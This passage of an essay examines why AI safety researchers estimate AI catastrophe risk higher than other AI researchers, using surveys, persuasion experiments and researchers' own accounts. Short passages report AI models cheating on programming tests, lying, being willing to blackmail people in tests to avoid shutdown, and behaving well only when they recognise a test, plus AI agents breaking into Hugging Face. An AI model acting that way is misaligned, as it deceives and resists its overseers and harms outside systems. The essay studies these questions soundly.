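Researchers also probably don't decide whether to leave on their risk estimate alone. Neel Nanda, who is worried himself, told Palisade that he would leave Google DeepMind if he didn't believe his work there directly reduced the risk. For someone who reasons like this, staying depends as much on whether the work helps as on how large the danger is. A researcher who puts the risk at 50% may leave because they think nothing can be done, while one who puts it at 10% may stay for decades because they think their project is useful.

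The departures that become news are a biased sample. Millions of people read a resignation that warns about the end of humanity. Someone who concludes after three years that the risk is about 2%, and moves to a team that works on recommendation systems, has no reason to announce it. The case that Chris_Leong complained about is one of the few visible departures by less worried people, and it became visible because it annoyed others. Palisade's interviews have the same bias, because Palisade says that mainly people with something to say agreed to take part. So I don't think the known cases can show whether more worried or less worried people leave at a higher rate. That would take a list of everyone who joined an organisation in a given year, with their risk estimates when they joined and when they left.

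### Who answers the surveys

Most of what is known about other AI researchers' estimates comes from the AI Impacts surveys, and most of the people invited don't reply. One in ten replied in December 2024, down from 15% in 2023. The earlier surveys were much smaller, with 352 respondents in 2016 and 738 in 2022, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

Rates like these are normal. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26%, but an expected rate of only about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A survey of life scientists had a response rate of 15.7%. But even with a normal response rate, results can be misleading if the people who reply differ from those who don't.

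Critics of the 2023 survey thought the people who answered it differed from those who didn't. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he read the questions and declined to answer because many were written from the point of view of people who expect catastrophe. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, answered and regretted it. He objected that the questions invited speculation about extinction without naming any mechanism. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because she generally doesn't respond to strangers asking her to do more work. She suspected that the survey attracted junior people with less email and people who were keen to be heard. Some critics also pointed to the funding AI Impacts had received from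 organisations connected with effective altruism.

Only Dietterich's reason is directly about opinion. If many people refused for his reason, the survey would miss sceptics. Mitchell's reason would leave out busy people, who may be more or less worried than average.

Complaints of this kind are older than the AI Impacts surveys. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom report on a survey they ran in 2012 and 2013. One invited expert told them, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." Müller and Bostrom feared that people who thought human-level AI was far off would be less likely to answer, so they picked 28 non-respondents at random and pressed them by personal email. Three answered, and all three expected human-level AI earlier than their group's mean. Two also expected it earlier than the median. Their answers don't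 support the fear, but three people are too few to settle anything, and the question was about when human-level AI would arrive, not how dangerous it would be.

Later researchers compared respondents and non-respondents using public information such as citations, which they could collect without anyone's cooperation. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first AI Impacts survey, compares 406 respondents with 399 randomly chosen non-respondents. Respondents averaged 2,741 citations and 8.6 years in the field, compared with 4,528 citations and 11.1 years for non-respondents. Women made up 5.4% of respondents and 10% of non-respondents. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey by another team, which found that respondents had lower h-indexes (a measure of how much a researcher publishes and how often others cite it) and were more likely to work at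 universities. Both results agree with Mitchell's guess about junior people. Neither team could check what non-respondents thought about the risk, which was the critics' concern.

Katja Grace, who has led all four AI Impacts surveys, published *FAQ*, a defence of the 2023 round, on 31 October 2025 (Grace, 2025). She concedes that AI safety researchers are probably more likely to take part and that some people refuse because of their opinions, but argues that neither group is large enough to matter much.

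Part of her case is that the invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. AI Impacts also paid respondents about $50 each, which gave people with no strong feelings a reason to answer. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, and of the pages they could see, only the third mentioned extinction. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end.

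Dietterich would be among the 15%. If the 2,778 respondents were the other 85%, then about 490 people looked at the survey and left. Even if all of them would have answered 0%, including them would only lower the median to the answer that is now at about the 41st percentile. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the 45th percentile was still 5%, so the new median might be 5% or a little lower. People who were put off by the questions themselves can't have made a large difference to the median.

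Bias from people who never opened the survey is harder to rule out. Recipients might have recognised AI Impacts or Grace's name and guessed what the survey was about. Grace replies that the different logos and affiliations she tried in 2022 got similar response rates, though she says this wasn't a careful experiment. In 2024 she added a link where people who didn't want to take part could say why. Twelve of the many thousands of recipients did, and two of them said they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research.

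Her best evidence comes from a question about how much thought respondents had given to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% said it had been a particular interest, which is a rough upper limit on the share of safety researchers in the sample. Among those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", the median risk estimate was 5%, the same as for all respondents. People who have barely considered the subject are unlikely to have taken the survey to raise the alarm about it.

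I find this convincing evidence against the claim that activists produced the 5% figure. It is less conclusive about sceptics, because the test includes only people who responded, and someone who has hardly thought about superhuman machines may also find the topic silly and delete the email.

The same question provides a small check on Trammell's filter. Respondents who had given the subject a lot or a great deal of thought gave only somewhat higher estimates than the others. Both his filter and real persuasion would produce a rise, but among AI researchers in general the rise is much smaller than both the jump in the reading example and the gap between AI researchers and people who work on safety.

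We can calculate how much bias it would take to change the picture. In December 2024, 51% of respondents gave a risk estimate of at least 10%. If these worried researchers were k times as likely to answer as the rest, the true share of worried researchers is (0.51/k)/(0.51/k + 0.49).

| How much likelier worried researchers were to answer | Response rate among the worried | Response rate among the rest | True share of worried researchers |
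|---|---|---|---|
| No difference | 10% | 10% | 51% |
| 1.5 times | 12.4% | 8.3% | 41% |
| 2 times | 14.9% | 7.5% | 34% |
| 3 times | 19.8% | 6.6% | 26% |

Any of these rows is possible with a response rate of 10%. For scale, the largest demographic difference that Grace reports is that women answered at about 66% of the average rate, a ratio of 1.5. Opinions about a subject that the invitation didn't mention probably affected response rates less than that, although the invitation linked to earlier surveys and some recipients will have known what AI Impacts does. A factor of 2 or 3 seems unlikely to me, but 1.5 does not.

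The median is less sensitive to who replies. About a quarter of respondents said about 1% or less. For the true median to be 1% instead of 10%, people with such low estimates would have to have been only a third as likely to reply as everyone else.

Not all of the known biases push the estimates up. People who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely as average to respond in 2023, and they gave higher risk estimates, so their under-representation slightly lowered the overall figure. Women were also under-represented, and they expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. The absence of researchers from the leading AI companies could have raised or lowered the figure.

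Critics complain that concerned people are more likely to answer the AI Impacts survey. If so, AI researchers in general are less worried than the survey suggests, and the gap between them and safety researchers is larger than it looks. The same bias in surveys of the safety field would have the opposite effect. Only about 38% of the people Bensinger contacted replied, and the summit's figures leave out attendees who didn't agree to share their answers. Nobody has compared either group with the colleagues whose answers are missing. About half of Bensinger's respondents gave at least 30%, the median, on his second question. If people that worried were twice as likely to reply as the others, the arithmetic used in the table would put the true share at about a third.

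## What contact with the arguments does to people's estimates

People who work on AI safety often say that the more seriously anyone thinks about AI risk, the more worried they become. If that is true of people in general, and not only of those who stay in the field, changes of mind could explain much of why safety researchers are more worried than other AI researchers. Surveys show how strongly worry correlates with having thought about AI risk, and a few researchers have recorded people's views before and after exposure to the arguments.

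### Are people who have thought more also more worried?

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median risk estimate of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought about them "a little" or "very little". The difference is in the direction the claim predicts, but it is only a fifth of the gap between 5% and the summit attendees' 25% in percentage points, or a third in log-odds.

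One table in the paper on the 2023 survey seems to show a far stronger effect, but its 71% figure is probably a mistake. The table covers a different question, about how good or bad the long-run consequences of human-level AI would be. It reports that 34% of respondents who had thought little put more than a 10% chance on an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction, compared with 71% of those who had thought a lot. But only about 38% of all 2,704 respondents, or some 1,030 people, put at least 10% on that outcome. If the table were right, the 621 who had thought little and the 1,113 who had thought a lot would account for about 1,000 of them, leaving fewer than 30 among the other 970 respondents.

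The same table gives 41% as the share of people who had thought a lot and who put more than 10% on an extremely *good* outcome. If somebody swapped the 71% and the 41%, the figures are consistent. The combined share for the two groups is then 38%, and the figures agree with another table in the paper, where both groups give a median of 5% for an extremely bad outcome. The share of worried researchers would then rise from 34% to 41% with more thought, a difference about as modest as that between the medians.

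*Analysis of AI Safety Surveys for Field Building Insights* found that in the 2022 data, too, the more respondents had thought about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the more they believed in an existential risk and in giving safety research a higher priority. The researchers who ran the 2023 survey warn against reading much into such results, since people may think a lot about a subject because it worries them.

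In Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, respondents rated their knowledge of several AI safety terms from 0 ("never heard of it") to 4 ("know it well") and their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement). Those who knew the term "instrumental convergence" better tended to agree less that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. The correlation was −0.23, which means that familiarity with the term accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers.

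Other terms gave similar results. Among respondents who knew about "scalable oversight", the search for ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off" an AI that misbehaves, compared with 41% of the rest. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, but that figure is the share who knew it well or fairly well. About 16% more knew a little about it, and 63% had at most heard the name.

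Field emailed about 1,090 people and estimates that 10% replied. He accepts that experts who were already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from one programme, the ERA:AI fellowship in Cambridge, where Field was a fellow when he ran the survey.

Field's averages for the safety researchers also almost certainly come from only seven people, because all nine are multiples of one-seventh (1.57 is 11/7 and 4.71 is 33/7, for example). On the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, the safety researchers averaged 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry.

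Seven people could supply most of the correlation by themselves. Field's percentages for each type of job fit 8 safety researchers among 86 respondents, but his averages for them fit only 7 people, so p, their share of those who rated the statements, is about 0.08. Suppose they scored 2 points higher than everyone else on familiarity with instrumental convergence, and that among everyone else familiarity had nothing to do with worry. Their answers on the "overstated" statement were about 1.7 points lower than the others'. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread around the average, was 1.19 for that statement and, judging by the shares who knew the term, about 1.3 for familiarity. The correlation would then be

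−p(1 − p) × 1.7 × 2 / (1.19 × 1.3) ≈ −0.16

If so, roughly two thirds of Field's result reflects only that safety researchers are more worried than other people and know their own field's vocabulary.

Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. Selection would produce the same link between scepticism and unfamiliarity, because people who find the first arguments weak stop reading before they reach terms like instrumental convergence.

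### What a reading, a conversation or a talk does

Field also ran an experiment, which, unlike his correlations, can show whether reading the arguments changes people's views. The survey software randomly gave each respondent one of four short texts. One was an excerpt by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, summarising the fears about alignment. Another came from *Situational Awareness*, in which Leopold Aschenbrenner describes a dramatic near future. A third was Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which warns mostly about other technologies. The fourth, a *WIRED* article about blocking malicious uses of AI, served as the control because it mentions neither human-level AI nor existential risk. Respondents then rated the nine statements again.

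Respondents' answers moved slightly towards concern, but the change was not statistically significant, and the texts had similar effects. Field concludes that experts hold coherent world views that are hard to shift and that some may be defensive. Some also had specific objections. One complained that the text extrapolated from a graph, which they said nobody with a scientific mind would do.

The result counts a little against Field's suggestion about unfamiliarity. If sceptics mainly lacked the ideas, a clear explanation by a famous computer scientist should have changed their views more than a magazine article on another subject did. But the experiment was too small to rule out a sizeable effect. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 per text. If people's answers before and after reading correlate at 0.8, comparing two groups of that size would have an 80% chance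 of detecting a true difference of about 0.6 points on the five-point scale. That is about a third of the 1.7-point gap between academics and safety researchers on the "overstated" statement, so the experiment could have missed an effect that large one time in five. Field also never asked for a probability, and a researcher who went from 5% to 8% might have given the same answer both times.

A conversation gives people more time, and they can raise objections and get answers. Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, talked with 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in February and March 2022. *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (Gates, 2022) looks for patterns in these conversations. Gates chose nearly all of the researchers at random from authors at two leading machine learning conferences. In a talk at Stanford, Gates (2022) explained that the invitation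 did not mention the risks of advanced AI, to avoid attracting people who were already worried. In an early count of 86 interviews, about 39% of the researchers had heard of AI alignment and 76% had heard of AI safety.

Gates presented two arguments in interviews with 97 researchers. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from switching them off. Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. Of those, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had caused them to do something new in their work.

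These figures are high for an hour's conversation, and the invitation makes it hard to attribute them to an audience that came looking for reasons to worry. If the 15 researchers who did not reply or whom Gates did not email are all counted as answering no, 43% of the full group still reported a lasting effect. But the question was yes-or-no and did not cover which way beliefs had moved, so a researcher who came away thinking the case for AI catastrophe was weaker than they had supposed would also have answered yes.

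There was no control group either. Several striking AI systems appeared in April and May 2022, after the interviews, and Gates's talk shows that forecasters on the website Metaculus then moved their date for an early form of general AI closer. Some of the interviewees would probably have changed their minds that year without the conversation. They were asked specifically about the interview's effect, but people are poor at working out months later what changed their minds, and they may have been inclined to credit an interviewer who had given them an hour of attention.

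Gates asked 58 of the researchers whether they had changed their mind about anything during the interview, and 24 said yes. Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated or unlikely to have changed their mind, so the share among all interviewees was lower than 41%. Those who said yes were much more likely to report a lasting effect months later (a rank correlation of 0.49 among 50 people). Some researchers also revised their views as they talked. Thirty said at some point that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do roughly any human job, would never arrive, and nine of them also gave a date for it. Gates checked four of the nine, and all four had said "never" first.

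If worry leads people into safety work, researchers who accept the arguments should be keener to do it. The interviews also tested this, perhaps unintentionally. Gates asked 55 of the researchers, in various ways, whether they would work on alignment. Thirty-five said no, 13 were interested but had reservations, and 3 already did. Gates had expected researchers who were more sympathetic to the arguments to be more interested, but they largely weren't. The researchers seemed to be considering whether they were free to start an alignment project and whether one existed close to their current work. None of the twelve who later did something new at work had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview.

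So being persuaded may be a weaker reason to change jobs than it sounds, at least for established researchers with a specialism to protect. The finding is tentative because Gates mostly asked people who had not rejected the arguments outright, which would hide part of any link between sympathy and interest. Students choosing a first job may also behave differently from conference authors.

The Harvard event in March 2026 gives the most direct measure of a change in risk estimates. Nate Soares of MIRI spoke for about 13 minutes, and the physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35, raising counterarguments he had collected beforehand. The audience had another 13 minutes. Kestin and Soares, who report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, could match the before and after answers of 89 of the roughly 180 attendees.

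The mean answer rose by only 6.4 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, because 54 of the 89 people chose the same range both times, while 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, or from 50% to 70% using the middle of each range, which makes the effect look larger than it was. How far people moved depended on how much they had already heard about the arguments.

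| How much people had heard before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The result in the last row depends on two people whose estimates fell, so it is weak evidence about experts. The pattern across the other rows is much better supported. People who had heard more of the arguments did not start with higher estimates, so they had as much room to rise as newcomers did. The most likely explanation is that an argument changes people's estimates most the first time they hear it.

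Before the talk, people who had heard a great deal about AI risk gave much the same estimates as people who had heard a little, which is a problem for the claim that more thinking means more worry. Afterwards, the more familiar people were on average less worried than the newcomers. But people who have barely heard of AI risk probably go to an evening lecture on it only if the idea already alarms them, while people who know the debate well may go out of professional interest or to disagree. The newcomers in the audience would then be more worried than newcomers in general, which can hide a link between familiarity and worry in the wider population.

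Kestin and Soares had no control group and asked for the second answer straight after the talk, when people may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker. Forty people answered only the first survey. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise was 4.4 points, not 6.4. Nobody asked the audience again weeks later. Gates's follow-up partly makes up for this, though it did not measure the size of the change.

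### How much the audience brought with it

The Harvard figures can be used to roughly separate the difference that existed before people heard the arguments from the difference added afterward, which nobody has done for safety researchers. In 2023, the AI authors' mean answer to nearly the same question was 16.2%. The audience's mean was 34.3 points higher than that before the talk and 40.7 points higher after it, so about five sixths of the final gap already existed before the talk. The share is slightly higher, at 87%, when calculated from the log-odds of the three means.

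This result is only suggestive evidence for selection, because the 34 points include any effect that earlier books, articles and talks had on people's estimates. Only one of the 89 had heard nothing about AI risk before, and 42 had heard a great deal or called themselves experts.

AI researchers are also the wrong comparison group, because most of the audience worked outside academia or had retired. The natural comparison is with similar people on the same mailing lists who did not attend. The two surveys also differed in date and wording.

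An hour-long talk is short compared with a career, so it would contribute little even if contact with the arguments were the main reason safety researchers worry. But the result does rule out the simple reading that high estimates in a self-selected group must come from whoever spoke to it last.

If the newcomers started near the audience's average, they rose from about 50% to about 62%, a change of 0.49 in log-odds. In the range of the AI researchers' answers, the same change would take somebody from 5% to about 8%. That is a real effect for one evening, but most of the gap between 5% and 25% would remain.

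### Weeks and months of argument

Longer contact with the arguments did little to bring estimates of AI risk closer together in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament in the summer of 2022 to see whether debate could settle disagreements about the largest risks. Participants included experts on each risk and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), a summary of an interview with the economist Ezra Karger, the AI experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3% on average, while the superforecasters put it at 0.38%.

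The odds implied by those figures differ by a factor of about eight, a larger gap than the one between the AI authors' 5% and the summit's 25%. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that people would build powerful AI by 2100, but they disagreed about what would happen next.

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a smaller group, using adversarial collaboration, a method designed to help people on opposite sides work out together why they disagree. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how it brought together 22 forecasters and experts, some concerned and some sceptical about the danger of AI over the next century. The participants read a great deal of new material and argued with people who held the opposite view, but neither side changed its estimates much.

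The institute also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would bring the two sides closer together. When it paired concerned participants with sceptics, their estimates of the chance of catastrophe differed by an average of 22.7 percentage points. The most useful crux was whether, before 2030, an outside evaluator would find that an AI model had highly dangerous abilities. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap by only 1.2 points.

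That counts against the view that the arguments worry whoever spends enough time on them. The sceptics spent far longer on the case for AI catastrophe than Gates's interviewees or the Harvard audience did, and well-informed people explained it to them. Their resistance is more striking because the institute chose participants for their extreme views. People chosen this way usually give slightly less extreme answers when asked again, since extreme answers are partly due to chance. Some convergence should therefore have happened even if nobody had learned anything.

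But the collaboration was not much like working in AI safety. Each side heard the other's best case, whereas a newcomer to the field mostly hears the case for worry. The participants had also already taken a position, and some of the sceptics may have been people the arguments could never have persuaded. People who enter the field are probably easier to persuade than people recruited as sceptics. With 22 participants, the result is better evidence that long contact *can* leave people unmoved than that it usually does.

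Part of the disagreement was about timing. 80,000 Hours notes that even the sceptics saw a 30% chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI over the next thousand years. A sceptic who expects AI to become dangerous only slowly can accept every argument about misaligned goals without raising their estimate for this century much. The surveys of AI researchers would count such a person as worried or unworried depending on whether the question had an end date.

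### From an evening to a career

Many safety researchers first spend weeks on the arguments in introductory courses and fellowships. The most relevant data that people in the field have publicly mentioned are the before-and-after surveys from the Alignment Jams. In a comment on *Analysis of AI Safety Surveys for Field Building Insights*, the organisers offered to share the results from the first two events privately, with names removed. They also offered a survey of 70 people about the arguments for AI risk, which they described as "basically, 'what converted you'".

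The second survey can't measure belief change, because its question assumes that respondents changed their minds. People who had always been worried have nothing to report, and people whom the arguments didn't persuade are unlikely to have been among the 70. The before-and-after data could be more useful if the organisers matched each person's two answers, as Kestin and Soares did. Otherwise, participants who lost interest and left early would be missing from the second average, and the group would seem to have grown more worried.

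The interviews, talks and debates above covered ordinary AI researchers, a lecture audience and forecasters, over periods from five minutes to a few months. None of them tracked anyone into a safety job, so any conclusion about careers is an extrapolation.

The Harvard table offers a crude way to do that. Suppose an AI researcher starts at 5% and attends an event like the one at Harvard at each stage of familiarity in turn. Each time, their log-odds move as far as that group's average moved from 50%. The first event takes them to about 8%, the second to 11% and the third to 13%. If they then moved down as the self-described experts did, they would finish at 11%. In log-odds, 13% is a little over halfway from 5% to 25%.

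The calculation assumes that each rise lasts and that people who start at 5% respond like people who start at 50%. Both assumptions are generous, and the forecasters' experience suggests that the second may be wrong. A career also contains far more than three events, but the rises get smaller quickly. If that pattern is real, people's estimates change mostly during their first few encounters with the arguments. Many safety researchers had those encounters years before their first job, so a baseline taken on the first day of work would already include most of the effect.

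Years in the field might also change people's estimates in ways that a talk can't. Researchers who test new models for dangerous abilities see results before the public does, and some of those results may be reassuring. Others work among colleagues who consider 25% a normal estimate of the chance of catastrophe, which could raise their own estimates without adding any evidence. A few years of failure or progress on a problem may change how hard a researcher thinks it is. The short studies can't separate these effects or show whether, together, they raise or lower estimates.

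Any such change would also have to be compared with the change among people who never entered the field, and AI Impacts began to collect data of that kind on AI researchers in general. For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, it contacted everyone who had completed its 2016 survey or another team's 2019 survey and gave them the questions they had answered before, to create a panel that would show how the same people's answers had changed. The published summary gives results for all respondents together and does not report the panel separately.

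## What researchers say about how their views changed

Nobody has published a study that surveys the same safety researchers over time, so the only evidence covering whole careers comes from researchers' own accounts. Some were worried before they took the job, and some entered the field after an argument persuaded them. Others report that years of work increased or reduced their worry. Few fit only one of these patterns, and few quantify how worried they were.

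### Worried before they started

The researcher who posts on LessWrong as LawrenceC began a PhD in autumn 2018 with a view of AI close to MIRI's. In *How my views on AI(S) have changed over the last 5.5 years*, which he posted around spring 2024, he recalls expecting AI to overtake people very quickly once somebody found the missing insights. He imagined two main outcomes, a utopia and an AI that instantly defeated all of humanity.

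Erik Jenner held a similar view when he began an AI safety PhD in 2022. In *How my views on AI have changed over the last 1.5 years*, from early 2024, he says that some of his old views, including that the outcome would be either utopia or everyone dying, seem to have been copied from his "ingroup". He also thinks his views changed less during those 18 months than in the 18 months before the PhD. If he is right, a study that first measured his views on the day he started would have missed the larger change. This is one person's impression, but it is consistent with how the Harvard audience responded, since their estimates changed most on early contact with the arguments.

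Both men were worried before they started the work, but that doesn't mean they had always been worried. Neither describes a time before he had heard the arguments.

### Persuaded first, then involved

In *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* (2026), a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum describes reading "List of Lethalities" in 2022. In that essay, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky gave dozens of reasons to expect that misaligned AI will kill everyone. The contributor found the essay frightening and intellectually convincing but did little about it.

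The contributor later became more involved in effective altruism and AI safety, read more, and came to prefer a milder view in which AI would mainly disrupt the economy and destroy jobs. The argument they had encountered before this involvement had not made extinction within a few years feel plausible, and the involvement seems to have had a calming effect. Extinction began to feel plausible only when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026.

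Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose *Situational Awareness* was one of the texts in Field's experiment, recalls in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) that a couple of years earlier he had assumed plenty of people were working on the problem and had found the fuss slightly distasteful. When he saw the field up close, he found that far fewer people worked on alignment than he had supposed. He also thought their research was badly off track, although he still considered the problem solvable. He joined OpenAI's alignment effort later in 2023. The shortage of researchers, which outsiders could easily miss, worried him more than any argument about how AI systems behave.

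The most famous changes of mind are those of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of modern AI. In 2023, after decades of building it, both publicly warned that it might threaten humanity.

### More worried after years on the problem

In April 2021 Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, in which he put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10%. In a later essay he says he has come to give less weight to his gut, which was more sceptical of doom than his reasoning. If that explains part of the rise, that part came from trusting an argument he had already made and required no new facts about AI.

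The rise from 5% to 10% is also the same size as the rise in the AI authors' median between 2023 and 2024, which did not depend on any of them taking a safety job.

*Have we already lost?* (2026), a series of posts from April 2026, explains why its writer had become more pessimistic since 2024. The writer had co-written the blog post that set out the idea of responsible scaling policies, in which AI companies promise to stop scaling up their models if tests reveal dangers they can't handle. Five things had gone wrong:

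- Voluntary promises looked unlikely to hold. Most companies' versions were looser than the original idea, and Anthropic had weakened its own.
- AI was improving fast enough that nobody could rule out nearly full automation of coding by 2028.
- The most ambitious technical research, such as attempts to understand neural networks from the inside, had not paid off in a big way.
- Most of the field's talent had gathered at Anthropic, so any mistake that company made would matter more.
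- The US government opposed "AI safety" by name and had damaged the prospects for international cooperation.

Only the disappointing research is clearly something a person learns by doing the work. The promises, the speed of progress and the government's attitude were in the news, so an attentive outsider could have become more pessimistic for the same reasons. Much of this rise in pessimism may therefore be a period effect, a change that also affected people outside the field. The writer gives no risk estimate to show how large the rise was.

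### Less worried after years on the problem

LawrenceC says his own estimate has "substantially decreased" since 2018, even though he came to expect human-level AI by about 2035 instead of 2050 to 2060. He gives three reasons. Many more people were working on safety (perhaps 300 to 1,000, up from about 20), which gave him more faith that people would be reasonable. He thought governments might slow AI down substantially. And simple, improvised methods for controlling AI systems looked more likely to keep working as the systems became more powerful.

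Two of these reasons had weakened by April 2026. LawrenceC had taken comfort from people's good sense and from governance, but *Have we already lost?* lists broken promises and a hostile government among its reasons for pessimism. The third reason held up better. In its third part, *Have we already lost?* gives reasons for hope, including that improvised alignment methods had worked on more capable models than some people expected. Another was that no model had deliberately sabotaged a lab's work, though three months later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

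Jan Leike gives the most detailed account of what reassured him. In *Alignment is not solved*, published in January 2026, he says that early in 2025 he was nervous enough to write an internal memo at Anthropic. AI companies had begun to rely much more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. Among the resulting models, one of Anthropic's cheated on programming tests, one of OpenAI's often lied, and most were willing to blackmail people in tests to avoid being shut down.

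By the end of 2025 Leike was more optimistic about alignment than he had ever been. His main evidence came from automated audits. Researchers give one AI system a scenario to investigate, that system tries to get another to misbehave, and a third judges the transcript. Anthropic's September model did much better than its May models, and the November model did better still. Blackmail and similar behaviour had fallen to nearly zero after fairly simple changes to the training data.

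Leike calls the audits very imperfect, and he was judging models that his own company had built. A model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test, although he reports that removing some training data made the November model less suspicious of tests and better behaved. He says nobody knows how to align systems whose work people can no longer follow, and he hopes AI systems will first become good enough at alignment research to solve that problem. One reader replied that AI researchers that were all copies of similar models would make the same mistakes, with nobody independent to catch them.

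Researchers can be optimistic about alignment and still think the risk is high, because a solvable problem may go unsolved. Leike gives no probability of catastrophe and warns that progress may soon leave little time. Ryan Greenblatt has written that misalignment risk could fall to 7% if governments had the will to coordinate and people invested heavily in safety, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026). Someone who doubts those conditions will be met could accept his estimate and still expect a much higher risk.

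Jenner's case falls between the two. He became less worried that early powerful AI systems would scheme against people, partly because researchers at Redwood Research, a nonprofit, convinced him that careful developers could make scheming hard. But he became more aware of other dangers, such as companies skipping simple precautions, or a failure with later, more capable systems. Overall he was "not much more optimistic", so a survey would have shown almost no change in his views, even though his reasons for them had changed a great deal.

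Declines in worry are harder to document among some of the field's best-known doubters. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope have argued in public that AI will be easier to control than many of their colleagues fear. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts collected the gaps she saw in the case for catastrophe. She argues, for example, that AI systems that learn to draw faces almost never leave out the nose, so systems that learn human values from examples may not leave out anything essential either. These are reasons to be less worried, but they don't show that any of the three used to be more worried. Someone who has always been optimistic fits none of the four patterns.

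### Colleagues as a cause

A reader of LawrenceC's PhD account told him that his changes of mind closely matched those of the average person working on AI risk in the San Francisco Bay Area over the previous five to ten years. LawrenceC agreed, at least about the direction of the changes. A reader of Jenner's PhD account made a similar point, saying that nearly all his changes were what one would expect of somebody trying to fit in with a pleasant group of colleagues.

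Jenner thought he had good reasons for changing his views, but he had moved towards the views of people he talked to. He found it hard to tell how much of this was due to their arguments and how much to exposure or a wish to belong. He said that if he talked often to people who were sure that unaligned AI would kill everyone, he might drift back towards their view.

That would still be belief change, since joining the group caused it. But critics usually suspect that safety researchers make each other more worried, and in these two cases colleagues seem to have made their views more moderate. Social pressure moves people towards whatever their colleagues think. Here that was a calmer view than MIRI's 2018 outlook, but it would probably have been a more worried one for someone who arrived at 2%.

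### When a change of mind is a warning sign

Carlsmith gives a way to judge whether a rise in worry is suspicious. A person with consistent beliefs can't expect to become more worried on average, because anyone who did should already be more worried. So if their estimate of the risk is p, the chance that it will ever reach some higher figure q is at most p/q. Someone at 1%, for example, should see no more than a 10% chance of ever reaching 10%. A higher chance would put their average future estimate above 1%, even if the estimate fell to zero in every other case.

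This makes case B, in which the work produced the whole gap, look odd, because 72 of its 90 unworried entrants rose from 2% to 30%. Each of them should have seen at most a 1 in 15 chance of that, which would suggest about 6 such rises. One explanation is that AI turned out to be more dangerous than anyone expected, which would have raised all 90 estimates together. Otherwise, the original 2% was careless, or the people most open to persuasion were the ones who entered, or something other than evidence changed their minds.

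However, Carlsmith notes that some reasonable views imply a slow rise, such as the view that a likely event would carry a small risk. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that people will build powerful AI, and a 10% chance that it would cause a catastrophe if they did. Their estimate today is 8%. Four times out of five it will gradually rise to 10%, and otherwise it will fall to zero. Most people who reason like this will become a little more worried without making a mistake. This reasoning can't explain a rise from 5% to 25%, though.

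### What memory does to these accounts

Most of these writers are describing what they used to think from memory, and memory can distort change in either direction.

Gregory Markus (1986), a political scientist, studied Americans who had been interviewed in 1973 about issues such as women's roles and the rights of people accused of crimes. In 1982 they gave their current views and tried to recall their 1973 answers. On nearly every issue, the answers they recalled were closer to their 1982 views than to what they had actually said in 1973, so many had changed their minds without noticing.

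Michael Conway and Michael Ross (1984) found that people can also exaggerate how much they have improved. They had students rate their own study skills, then randomly assigned them to a study-skills course or a waiting list. Afterwards, the students who had taken the course remembered their original ratings as lower than they had been, while those on the waiting list made no systematic error. The course didn't improve anyone's grades.

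Ross later proposed an explanation for both results. People recall an old opinion mainly by starting from their current one and adjusting it according to whether they think they have changed. Most people think of their politics as stable, so they adjust too little. Someone who has just spent weeks on a course expects it to have worked, so they adjust too much.

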